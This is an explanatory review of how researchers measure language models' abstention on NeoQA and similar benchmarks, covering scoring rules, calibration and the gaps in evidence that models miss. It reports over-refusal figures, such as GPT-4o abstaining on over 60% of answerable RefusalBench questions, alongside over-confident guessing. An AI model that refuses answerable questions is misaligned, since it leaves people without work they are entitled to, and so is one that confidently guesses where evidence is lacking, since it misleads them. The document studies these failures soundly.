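Some of these models answered too many questions under the strict payoff. Qwen3-VL answered nearly all of them, and 74.1% of its answers were correct, but it lost about 0.3 points per question and would have done better by always abstaining. Others answered too few questions under the lenient payoff. Because each question has only two possible answers, guessing at random would earn an average of 1 point per question under this payoff, so a model should never abstain. Qwen3-VL Thinking abstained on more than three quarters of the questions. Some of these abstentions may not have been deliberate, because Berman and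 Deng also counted replies that ran out of space or ignored the required format.

Most models were more likely to abstain under the strict payoff on questions they had got wrong under the lenient one. The models could therefore partly distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones, but they hardly used this to adjust how many questions they answered. These are open models working on number sequences and video, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current models reading news.

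### The wording in NeoQA

NeoQA instructs models in its prompt to choose "Unanswerable" if any important detail is missing from the articles. This explicit standard is fair to the models because they do not have to guess how much inference is acceptable.

Glockner and colleagues tried several prompts on the three development timelines and kept the one with the highest ADTScore for each model, so not all models received the same prompt. With a single prompt for all, the ranking might depend on which model that prompt happened to suit. Choosing separately measures roughly the best balance each model can reach with the available wordings. Keeping the development timelines separate prevents the researchers from fitting the prompts to the test questions.

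The drawback is that differences between models' scores then also reflect differences between their prompts. A model that abstains more than another may be better at noticing gaps in the articles, or its prompt may push it harder towards "Unanswerable". The scores also somewhat overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use, where few people choose their wording by testing it on hundreds of labelled questions.

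Another comparison in the same paper shows that asking a model to reason step by step can greatly change its score. For Phi3 mini, a small Microsoft model, it raised the ADTScore from 12.9 to 41.9 and moved the model from last place among seven to third. Most of the gain came from more abstention. On multi-hop questions with a fact missing, the model's accuracy rose from 3.1% to 42.7%, while on answerable ones it fell from 79.8% to 53.8%. For the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, the same request lowered the score from 53.2 to 48.2, which put it behind the 14B version.

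### Whether a listed option gives too much away

A person who asks a chatbot about the news doesn't normally add "Unanswerable" to the question. Listing it as an option in a test signals that the articles don't answer some questions, which may lead a model to look for gaps when it otherwise wouldn't have. Glockner and colleagues include the option partly because Slobodkin and colleagues had found that it helps models abstain. That is reasonable for testing what models can do, but the result probably overestimates how often they would abstain without being prompted.

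The rise from 4% to 54% after one added line suggests that the difference could be large, although that line offered a phrase in free text and the models were small. The direction of the bias is known, because there is little reason to expect a model that fails to abstain when offered "Unanswerable" to do better without the reminder.

The argument for listing abstention as an option is that it makes abstentions easy to identify. Free-text replies are harder to classify, because a model may write that the articles are unclear and then name a likely answer anyway. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a grader that judged the whole reply counted 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for set phrases in the first sentence counted 1%.

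*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) has the same problem with models that search for evidence. When a user insisted on a claim and asked for confirmation, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 percentage points more often in the neutral-evidence condition. But the scoring rule counted "I cannot confirm this" as an abstention, and that is a natural reply to a request for confirmation. The rise may therefore come from the request as much as from the user's pressure.

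Multiple choice also means that Glockner and colleagues don't need another model to grade every answer, and it avoids marking a valid answer wrong when an ambiguous question allows a second reading. Grading is now less of a problem. In the trivia experiment, a language model grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for the phrase-matching program. Researchers could now run the same NeoQA instances with and without the listed option to measure how much of the abstention depends on it.

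## Scoring answers and abstentions

On an answerable instance, the model can pick the right answer, pick a distractor or abstain. Any definite answer to an unanswerable instance counts as wrong, so the only possible outcomes are a wrong answer and an abstention.

| Instance | Model's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | Correct |
| Answerable | Distractor | Misreading |
| Answerable | "Unanswerable" | Over-refusal |
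| Unanswerable | Any definite answer | Over-confident answering |
| Unanswerable | "Unanswerable" | Correct |

A scoring rule turns the counts of these outcomes into a number and sets how much each kind of error matters.

### Plain accuracy and the ADTScore

The simplest score is the share of all instances that the model gets right. This is misleading on NeoQA because 4,802 of the 5,959 instances are unanswerable. A program that always chose "Unanswerable" would score 80.6%, while Qwen2.5 32B, the best model in the main experiments, scores about 47.8%.

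Glockner and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for answerable instances (*a*) and unanswerable ones (*u*), and take the harmonic mean of the two. They call the result the Answer Deflection Tradeoff Score, or ADTScore, "deflection" being their word for abstention:

ADTScore = 2*au* / (*a* + *u*)

Qwen2.5 32B answered 79.4% of the answerable multi-hop questions and 67.3% of the answerable time-span questions correctly. Weighted by the number of instances, that makes *a* about 73.8%. Its accuracy on the four kinds of unanswerable instance ranged from 26.7% to 62.1%, which makes *u* about 41.5%. The score is then

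2 × 73.8 × 41.5 / (73.8 + 41.5) ≈ 53.1

or 53.2 in the paper, which works from unrounded figures.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. Accuracies of 60% and 60% give 60, while 90% and 30% give 45, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 60. A model that always or never abstains scores 0. Picking one of the seven options at random gives 14.3. Phi3 mini, when not asked to reason step by step, scored 12.9, worse than random, because it hardly ever abstained on three of the four kinds of unanswerable instance.

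A model raises its ADTScore most by improving on whichever type of instance, answerable or unanswerable, it handles worse. For Qwen2.5 32B, one more percentage point on the unanswerable instances would add about 0.8 to the ADTScore, while one more on the answerable instances would add less than 0.3. Glockner and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its ADTScore, so they probably tended to pick prompts that make over-confident models abstain more.

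Glockner and colleagues correctly describe the ADTScore as robust to an imbalance between answerable and unanswerable instances. Doubling the number of unanswerable instances, for example, would leave both accuracies unchanged. But the score depends on the mix of questions within each group. The false-premise and uncertain-specificity questions make up 52% of the unanswerable instances. Without them, *u* for Qwen2.5 32B would be 51.1% instead of 41.5%, and its ADTScore would be about 60. Some of those questions have debatable labels, as discussed in the section on building questions, so the choice to include them affects how good the models look.

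### How far random abstention gets

Imagine a perfect reader with no sense of whether the evidence is sufficient. It finds the right answer whenever the articles contain one, but before each question it tosses a weighted coin and abstains with probability *q*. Its accuracy is 1 − *q* on answerable instances and *q* on unanswerable ones. These add up to 1, so its score is

ADTScore = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

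A reader that abstains on a fair coin flip, and otherwise gets every answerable question right, scores 50, about three points below Qwen2.5 32B, the best model in the main experiments. The comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen2.5 32B, which also misreads articles. A reader that gets a share *r* of the answerable questions right when it answers can reach at most 2*r*/(1 + √*r*)² by random abstention, which is about 45 for *r* = 80%. Still, an ADTScore in the forties is not evidence that a model notices when the articles don't settle a question.

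Adding the two accuracies gives a better check. A model that abstains at random abstains equally often in both groups, so its two accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%. For Qwen2.5 32B they add up to 115%. It abstained on 41.5% of the unanswerable instances and on at most 26.2% of the answerable ones, because it answered the other 73.8% correctly. This gap of at least 15 percentage points shows that its abstentions depend on the evidence.

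Phi3 mini does not pass this check, even with the step-by-step reasoning that moved it up to third place. Its accuracies are then about 42.4% and 41.4%, which add up to only 84%. A model that abstained at random on 41.4% of all questions, and got 72% of the rest right where an answer existed, would have the same ADTScore of 41.9. This doesn't prove that Phi3 mini abstains at random, because it may notice gaps in the articles but also misread them often. Settling this would require knowing how often it abstained on answerable questions, which accuracy alone does not show because it counts both over-refusals and misreadings as errors. Reporting all five outcomes would provide this information with no extra work.

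### Points, penalties and thresholds

Another approach is to give points for each answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose confidence in its best answer is *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, the designer sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then beats abstaining when

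*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

and multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives

*p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, that is, *p* > *t*

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The previous section's version, which gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, is the same rule on a different scale. Subtracting *t* from each of those scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the scores used here.

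Ordinary accuracy does not penalize wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is never the best choice when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that an abstention can score lower than a fair answer with made-up details.

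Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, conclude that such tests help hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist, because developers tune and select models by these scores. The incentive is clear, but the proof doesn't show how much of the problem it causes. In *Why language models hallucinate*, an account for general readers, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

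NeoQA's incentives differ because "Unanswerable" earns full credit when it is the right answer. About four in five instances are unanswerable, so plain accuracy would reward too much abstention.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions without accompanying articles. The share of wrong answers below is the share of right answers minus the net score, which deducts 1 point for each wrong answer.

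| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It lowered accuracy for all four models but raised their net scores.

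In these runs the prompts did not tell the models how their answers would be scored. Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to the prompt, a setup they call an open rubric. Without the safeguard, this change raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model did adjust to the rule, but it still scored lower than with the safeguard. With open rubrics, the safeguard helped at every penalty they tried. For the no-penalty case, they changed the safeguard so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

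Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics are less realistic, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use, but the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize errors, and the model has to guess that penalty.

### A current example: AA-Omniscience

Some leaderboards now penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong guesses. The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers and allows no tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

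Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports as its main result a net score between −100 and 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions carry no penalty. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so this is the rule with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. At the beginning of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

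Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left only around 10% unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that about 59% of its responses were right, 5% were wrong and 36% were missing or partial answers.

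Claude Fable 5.1 evidently knew more of the answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at not giving wrong ones. Which of them comes out ahead depends on the penalty. With these same responses, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if a wrong answer cost less than about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%. Above that, Gemini 4 Carbon leads. (If the prompt had stated another penalty, the models might of course have responded differently.)

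The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. The confidence above which a guess raises the expected score therefore depends on the model's other results. It is about 60% for a model that gets 60% of questions right and 5% wrong, but about 44% for one that gets 30% right and 10% wrong.

AA-Omniscience gives the model no articles, so it tests only memory. A model that does well may abstain when it can't recall an answer and still fail to abstain when nothing in the Alveris articles connects Selvia Renek with #SourcingScandal.

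### From one point to a curve

The scores so far describe a model at a single level of caution. If the model gives a confidence for each answer, the designer can calculate its scores at other levels. The table shows ten invented instances, sorted by the model's confidence in its best definite answer. In each row, the last two columns show the result if the model answers that instance and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

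| Instance | Confidence | Evidence sufficient? | Best answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Yes | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | Yes | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | No | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 84% | Yes | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | Yes | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 70% | No | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 7 | 60% | Yes | Wrong | 70% | 43% |
| 8 | 50% | Yes | Right | 80% | 38% |
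| 9 | 40% | No | Wrong | 90% | 44% |
| 10 | 30% | No | Wrong | 100% | 50% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, where risk is the error rate among the answers given. A lower curve is better. If every right answer had a higher confidence than every wrong one, the risk would stay at zero up to 50% coverage, where the right answers run out. If confidence had nothing to do with being right, the risk would be about 50% everywhere. Changing the threshold only moves a model along its curve, whereas getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones lowers the curve. Cole and colleagues reported one point on such a curve when they found that they could keep 45.4% of PaLM's answers at 80% accuracy.

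At a threshold of 75%, the model in the table answers the first five instances and abstains on the others. Researchers often describe this with two more measures:

- The precision of abstention is the share of abstentions that were justified. The evidence is insufficient in three of the five cases where the model abstains, so precision is 60%.
- The recall of abstention is the share of unanswerable instances on which the model abstains. There are four, and it abstains on three, so recall is 75%.

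Instance 7 shows that "justified" can have two meanings. The articles settle the question, so by NeoQA's standard the abstention is an over-refusal. But the abstention also spared the user a wrong answer. If an abstention counts as justified whenever the answer would have been wrong, precision rises to 80%. The precision of abstention can therefore measure different things in different papers.

Abstention recall is the same as NeoQA's accuracy on unanswerable instances. The ADTScore does not include precision, which would overstate how well models abstain on NeoQA. Because 80.6% of the instances are unanswerable, abstaining at random would give a precision of 80.6%. Qwen2.5 32B abstained correctly about 1,993 times and over-refused at most 303 times, so its precision was at least 87%.

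None of these measures shows whether the confidences themselves are accurate. The usual measure for this is the expected calibration error. The designer sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the table, the five instances above the threshold have an average confidence of 90%, and 80% of the answers are right. The five below it have an average confidence of 50%, and 20% are right. The gaps are 10 and 30 points, so the calibration error is 20 points. (A real test needs far more answers and usually has ten or more groups.)

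A curve can sometimes be drawn without asking the model to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues suggest asking the same questions with several stated thresholds and comparing the right and wrong answers at each, to see whether the model abstains when it should. They call this behavioural calibration. The stated threshold had little effect on most of the models in the previous section, so their results would be nearly the same at every threshold.

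### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give the probability itself, and a scoring rule can grade it directly. A rule is called proper if the forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability it really believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is *r*, the expected Brier score is

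*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

A lower score is better, and the forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *r*. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For an event that doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

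The threshold rule is closely related. Multiplied by 1 − *t*, it gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer, takes away *t* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Now imagine applying it at every threshold from 0 to 1, to a model that answers wherever its confidence *p* exceeds the threshold. Adding up the points over all thresholds gives *p* − *p*²/2 if the answer is right and −*p*²/2 if it is wrong. In both cases this equals

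*y*/2 − (*p* − *y*)²/2

where *y* is now 1 for a right answer. The model has no influence on the first term, and the second is half the Brier score with a minus sign. So the Brier score amounts to testing a model at all thresholds with equal weight, while a single choice between answering and abstaining tests it at one. With a threshold of 75%, confidences of 76% and 99% lead to the same choice and earn the same points.

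Proper rules can also weight the thresholds unequally, and this makes a difference in practice. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used five proper rules as rewards for training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The training set contained 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, such as whether the US government would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. For each question, the model saw only information from before a cutoff date, and it had to give a probability. They then tested each version on 965 other questions:

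| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Weighted towards low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Weighted towards thresholds near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The event happened in 28.5% of the test questions, and a forecaster that answered 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of 0.204. Its calibration error would be zero, even though its answers would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error therefore needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

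The reward concentrated near 50% improved calibration least. This would be expected if a model learns little about thresholds that barely affect its reward, and a test with a single threshold is the extreme case of such a rule. However, the evidence is not strong, because the main comparison has only one training run for each reward, and Turtel and colleagues repeated the training only for the logarithmic and Brier rewards.

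### Does choosing "Unanswerable" test calibration?

ADTScore reflects the calibration of a model's probabilities only to a small extent. Suppose a model outputs the probability that the articles settle the question, chooses "Unanswerable" whenever this is below 50%, and always finds the right answer when there is one. If it gives 60% for every answerable instance and 40% for every unanswerable one, all its choices are correct and its ADTScore is 100. But its calibration error is 40 points, because the articles settle the question every time it gives 60% and never when it gives 40%.

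Suppose the model states a confidence of 19.4% for every instance, the share of answerable instances in NeoQA. It is perfectly calibrated, but it always abstains, so its ADTScore is 0. The ADTScore mostly measures whether a model can tell sufficient from insufficient evidence, how well it reads, and whether it sets a suitable threshold. Good calibration can help it set the threshold, but a model can also get the threshold right by following the prompt.

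Confidence can also refer to either of two things: whether an answer is true, or whether the articles establish it. The guesser in the first section, who was 90% sure of option 1 without the April article, could also be almost certain that the articles do not establish it, and be well calibrated on both judgements. Under the threshold rule at 75%, answering would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average if the designer marked answers by whether they were true in the storyline. If the designer used NeoQA's standard, the same answer would lose 3 points every time.

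The calibration error also depends on this choice. In the worked table, instances 3 and 6 count as wrong because the evidence is insufficient. If both answers are true in the storyline, scoring by truth would count all five answers above the threshold and two of the five below it as right. The calibration error would then fall from 20 points to 10 with no change in the model. When a model gives an over-confident answer on NeoQA, it may have failed to detect that the evidence was insufficient, or detected this and answered anyway because it rated its guess as likely to be true.

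The argument for the strict rule is that some readers want only what the articles establish. A journalist writing about Renek needs to be able to cite a source. If a model's inferences are right nine times in ten, one in ten still attributes a view to the wrong person, and the journalist can't tell which one without redoing the research. Calibration is measured over many answers, so it is little help to someone who has to publish a single answer.

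This is a good reason for NeoQA's strict marking, at least for work of that kind, but the result still doesn't measure calibration. It would often help the journalist more to be told that Renek doubted whether the programme could deal with systemic problems, and that she is probably the writer behind #SourcingScandal, though the articles don't confirm it. NeoQA's seven options don't include such an answer. Kalai and colleagues call their own division into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple", and would like tests to handle replies such as "I would guess" too.

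Researchers could keep NeoQA's strict standard and still measure calibration by asking the model for a probability for each of the seven options and counting "Unanswerable" as correct wherever a needed fact is missing. A proper scoring rule would then grade how well the model judges, across all thresholds, whether the articles contain enough information. If the model also gave the probability that its best definite answer was true, researchers could tell whether it had overlooked the missing fact or had noticed it and guessed.

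## Which gaps in the evidence models notice

Glockner and colleagues recorded which option each model chose, but did not ask the models for probabilities. The wrong choices show fairly clearly which gaps the models tend to miss.

### NeoQA's main experiment

The researchers tested seven open models. Six are three sizes of Microsoft's Phi3 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with between 3.8 and 32 billion parameters. The seventh, Phi3.5 MoE, is a "mixture of experts", which means it contains 16 smaller networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Every model received all the articles published up to the question date, except those that reported a withheld fact. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, but only on a random sample of 499 instances, because the full test would have cost too much.

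The table shows the percentage of correct choices. For the unanswerable kinds of question, the correct choice is to abstain. Only the last column is for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Multi-hop, answerable | Time-span, answerable | Multi-hop, fact missing | Time-span, fact missing | False premise | Uncertain specificity | ADTScore | ADTScore with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
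| Phi3 mini (3.8B) | 79.8 | 21.0 | 3.1 | 27.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| Phi3 small (7B) | 80.5 | 34.8 | 10.2 | 39.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| Phi3 medium (14B) | 79.7 | 53.8 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 24.6 |
| Phi3.5 MoE | 82.9 | 44.7 | 16.5 | 54.3 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.5 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.3 | 66.0 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
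| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4 | 67.3 | 41.7 | 62.1 | 38.6 | 26.7 | 53.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (499 instances) | 88 | 84 | 25.3 | 58 | 15 | 15 | 42.4 | not tested |

Phi3 mini did as well as the much larger Qwen2.5 32B on answerable multi-hop questions. But when one of the necessary facts was missing, Phi3 mini abstained on only 3.1% of the questions, compared with 41.7% for Qwen2.5 32B.

No model abstained on half of the false-premise or uncertain-specificity questions. Some of those labels are debatable, but too few to explain the result. People disagreed with 13% of the uncertain-specificity labels they checked, while Qwen2.5 14B, the best model on those questions, got 67% of them wrong.

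Reasoning step by step raised the scores of all four Phi models and lowered those of all three Qwen models, though the smallest Qwen model's score fell only slightly. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B got a few more answerable questions right (82.7% of multi-hop and 69.5% of time-span questions) but abstained less on all four unanswerable kinds. The Phi models gained mostly because they abstained more. So reasoning can increase or reduce abstention, at least in models of this generation.

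GPT-4 Turbo was the best reader in the table but scored about 11 points below Qwen2.5 32B. If its results are weighted like the full test, it was right on about 86% of answerable instances and 27% of unanswerable ones. The sum, 113%, is close to the 115% for Qwen2.5 32B, so by the check from the previous section, GPT-4 Turbo may distinguish the two groups about as well and lose points mainly because it answers too readily. Its sample has about 100 answerable instances, so small differences mean little.

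### A missing answer and a missing link

The evidence for a multi-hop question can lack the fact that contains the answer, the fact that identifies the bridge entity, or both. In the Alveris example, the July article contains the answer and the April article identifies the bridge entity.

The models abstained most readily when both facts were missing, which happened in 124 instances where the same articles had reported both. They abstained least when the answer was still there and only the link was gone. Glockner and colleagues also looked at which definite answers the models gave instead of abstaining:

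- When the link was missing, between 69.7% (Qwen2.5 7B) and 90.7% (Qwen2.5 14B) of each model's errors were the answer that would have been right with complete evidence. The models answered as if nothing were missing.
- When the answer was missing, between 52.9% and 77.9% of the errors were distractors.

This pattern makes sense if the models mostly look for an option that matches something in the articles. Without the April article, option 1 still repeats the July article almost word for word, and its only flaw is that the articles don't establish who the question is about. If the July article is removed instead, option 1 matches nothing, so a model that doesn't abstain has to choose an option for some other reason.

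Even then, the models chose the "right" answer more often than chance would predict. It made up between 22% and 47% of their errors, compared with about 17% if they had picked at random among the six definite answers. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 Turbo could guess many multi-hop answers without any articles, so some of the missing-link errors are probably guesses too.

A complete absence of evidence, however, is easy for models to notice. Zhang and colleagues, the Cambridge researchers who cut NeoQA's input to 18 documents, also ran the questions with no documents at all. Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 14B then chose "Unanswerable" every time, as did Qwen3 8B when it reasoned first. Only Qwen2.5 7B had real trouble, abstaining on 61% of the questions. These models do use the option when the gap is obvious, so a general refusal to use it does not explain their difficulty.

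### Questions a model can answer

Glockner and colleagues then compared each multi-hop question with its own unanswerable versions. They measured how strongly answering a question correctly with full evidence went together with abstaining when the link was missing. They used the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 (two yes/no results are always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). It was −0.374 for Qwen2.5 32B and −0.366 for Qwen2.5 14B. It was weaker for the Phi models, and almost zero for Phi3 mini.

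To illustrate a coefficient of −0.38, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with full evidence and abstains on 30 of the 100 once the link is removed. If the two results were unrelated, 24 of the 30 abstentions would fall on questions it had answered correctly. With a coefficient of −0.38, only 17 do. The model then abstains on about one in five of the questions it had answered correctly and about two in three of the others.

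The same but weaker link appeared for false-premise questions (−0.217 for Qwen2.5 32B) and uncertain-specificity questions (−0.250). Glockner and colleagues see this as a sign of shortcuts, because if a model finds an answer easily, it also finds it when it shouldn't.

A question seems to be easy mostly because of the passage with the answer, which is still in the input when only the link is missing. General caution may also explain part of the result. Over-refusals count as errors on answerable questions, and a question that makes a model abstain with both articles will probably make it abstain with one, which alone would produce a negative coefficient. But such caution should also show up when the answer is missing, and there the coefficients for the two larger Qwen models are almost exactly zero (0.010 and −0.008).

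Each coefficient compares questions given to the same model, so the coefficients don't show that better models are worse at noticing gaps. The two largest Qwen models had the strongest negative coefficients, but they also abstained most often when a fact was missing from a multi-hop question.

When a question asked for the time between two events and one of the dates was missing, the larger Qwen models and Phi3.5 MoE often still gave the duration that would have been right had both dates been given. Glockner and colleagues suspect that a model can guess the duration without checking that the dates in the articles belong to the events in the question.

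### Irrelevant articles

A model can establish that two articles support an answer just by finding them, but it has to check everything it received to establish that nothing connects Renek with the hashtag. One would therefore expect long inputs to make abstention harder.

Glockner and colleagues tested how input length affects performance on 209 multi-hop and 193 time-span questions, along with their unanswerable versions. They kept the relevant articles the same and added 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 irrelevant ones from the same storyline. All models did best with no irrelevant articles. Performance fell mostly with the first 20 and changed little after that. The smallest models, Phi3 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, lost the most.

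Qwen2.5 14B and Phi3 medium are similar in size but made different errors. With only the relevant articles, Qwen2.5 14B mostly abstained when a fact was missing, whereas Phi3 medium tended to keep its original answer when the link was missing. With 80 irrelevant articles added, Qwen2.5 14B no longer noticed the missing link and also kept its original answer.

The prompt trials on the development timelines give another view of this, because the inputs there contained only the relevant articles. These are the results there with the best prompt, followed by the results in the main experiment, where the input contained about 80 articles:

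| Kind of instance | Qwen2.5 14B, relevant only → all articles | Qwen2.5 32B, relevant only → all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, answerable | 72.4 → 76.3 | 70.5 → 79.4 |
| Time-span, answerable | 62.7 → 66.0 | 54.5 → 67.3 |
| Multi-hop, fact missing | 83.9 → 44.9 | 74.3 → 41.7 |
| Time-span, fact missing | 95.0 → 41.0 | 99.1 → 62.1 |
| False premise | 74.4 → 42.8 | 70.2 → 38.6 |
| Uncertain specificity | 63.1 → 32.7 | 59.0 → 26.7 |

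With the longer inputs, both models got more answerable questions right and abstained far less on the unanswerable ones. This is not a controlled comparison, because the storylines differ and the answerable instances in the main experiment have about eight relevant articles instead of two, which makes the facts easier to find. But the longer input is the most likely cause of the fall in abstention, which is large and consistent across the four kinds. A developer who tests a system on short inputs could easily conclude that it detects missing facts, and then find that it doesn't once the search component returns dozens of articles.

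### Where the key articles stand

Models can also miss evidence in long inputs because they overlook material in certain positions. Zhang and colleagues split their 18 documents into a beginning, middle and end of six each, and varied where the two necessary documents appeared. They used 402 NeoQA questions, the same number as in the experiment with irrelevant articles, and 1,246 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles from MuSiQue.

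On MuSiQue, accuracy depended heavily on where the documents were placed. Ministral 8B answered 29.7% of the questions correctly with both documents at the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each place it got 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of the two. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", because the document that is harder to notice limits how well the model does on the whole question. The distance between the two documents hardly mattered as long as both stayed in the same third.

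On NeoQA, the position of the two necessary articles made little difference. Qwen2.5 7B got 51.4% right with both at the beginning, 51.0% with both in the middle and 53.2% with both at the end. The topic of the other 16 articles mattered more. With only the two necessary articles, the model got 68.9% right. Adding 16 articles from the same storyline lowered this by about 17 points, and adding 16 from other storylines lowered it by about 9. So articles about the same people and events do roughly twice as much harm as unrelated ones, and they are the kind a search engine tends to return.

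The researchers also tried telling the models where to look, with a sentence beginning "The answer is in Document X and Document Y". When this sentence named the right documents, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 1.7 to 12.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the position. On NeoQA it rose by 0.5 to 6.4 points, and some of these gains were not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often fail because they overlook the evidence, not because they cannot combine it. This is convincing for MuSiQue, where pointing to the wrong documents lowered accuracy, but less so for NeoQA. Averaged over the three positions in NeoQA, Qwen2.5 7B got 51.9% right without a hint, 53.9% with a correct hint and 53.4% with a hint that named two wrong documents. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the correct location.

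A possible reason is that the hint also implies that an answer exists. "Unanswerable" was one of the options in this study, but both necessary articles were always present, so every abstention was an over-refusal and counted as an error. Implying that an answer exists should make these abstentions rarer, whichever documents the hint names. This remains a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of the errors were abstentions.

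### Newer models on similar tests

NeoQA tested models from 2024, which are now far behind the best. Glockner and colleagues could not test larger open models because of licences and company rules, and the Cambridge study also tested no model above 32 billion parameters. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from other benchmarks.

*RefusalBench* tested more than 30 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, by making a single change to a passage. Each change introduces one of six kinds of defect, such as ambiguity, contradiction or missing information, at one of three strengths. Models should still answer after a weak change, but after a medium or strong one they should abstain and state the reason.

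Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, abstaining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that required abstention. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models abstained, because an abstention for the wrong reason counts as a failure. GPT-4o, for example, failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the single-passage cases that required it, but named the right kind of defect in just 54.1%.

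GPT-4o also abstained on more than 60% of the answerable questions. *RefusalBench* had deliberately made the passages for those questions slightly doubtful, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary text. Models that over-refused more tended to give fewer over-confident answers, with a strong correlation of −0.78. The models therefore differed mostly in how cautious they were, and few kept both errors low.

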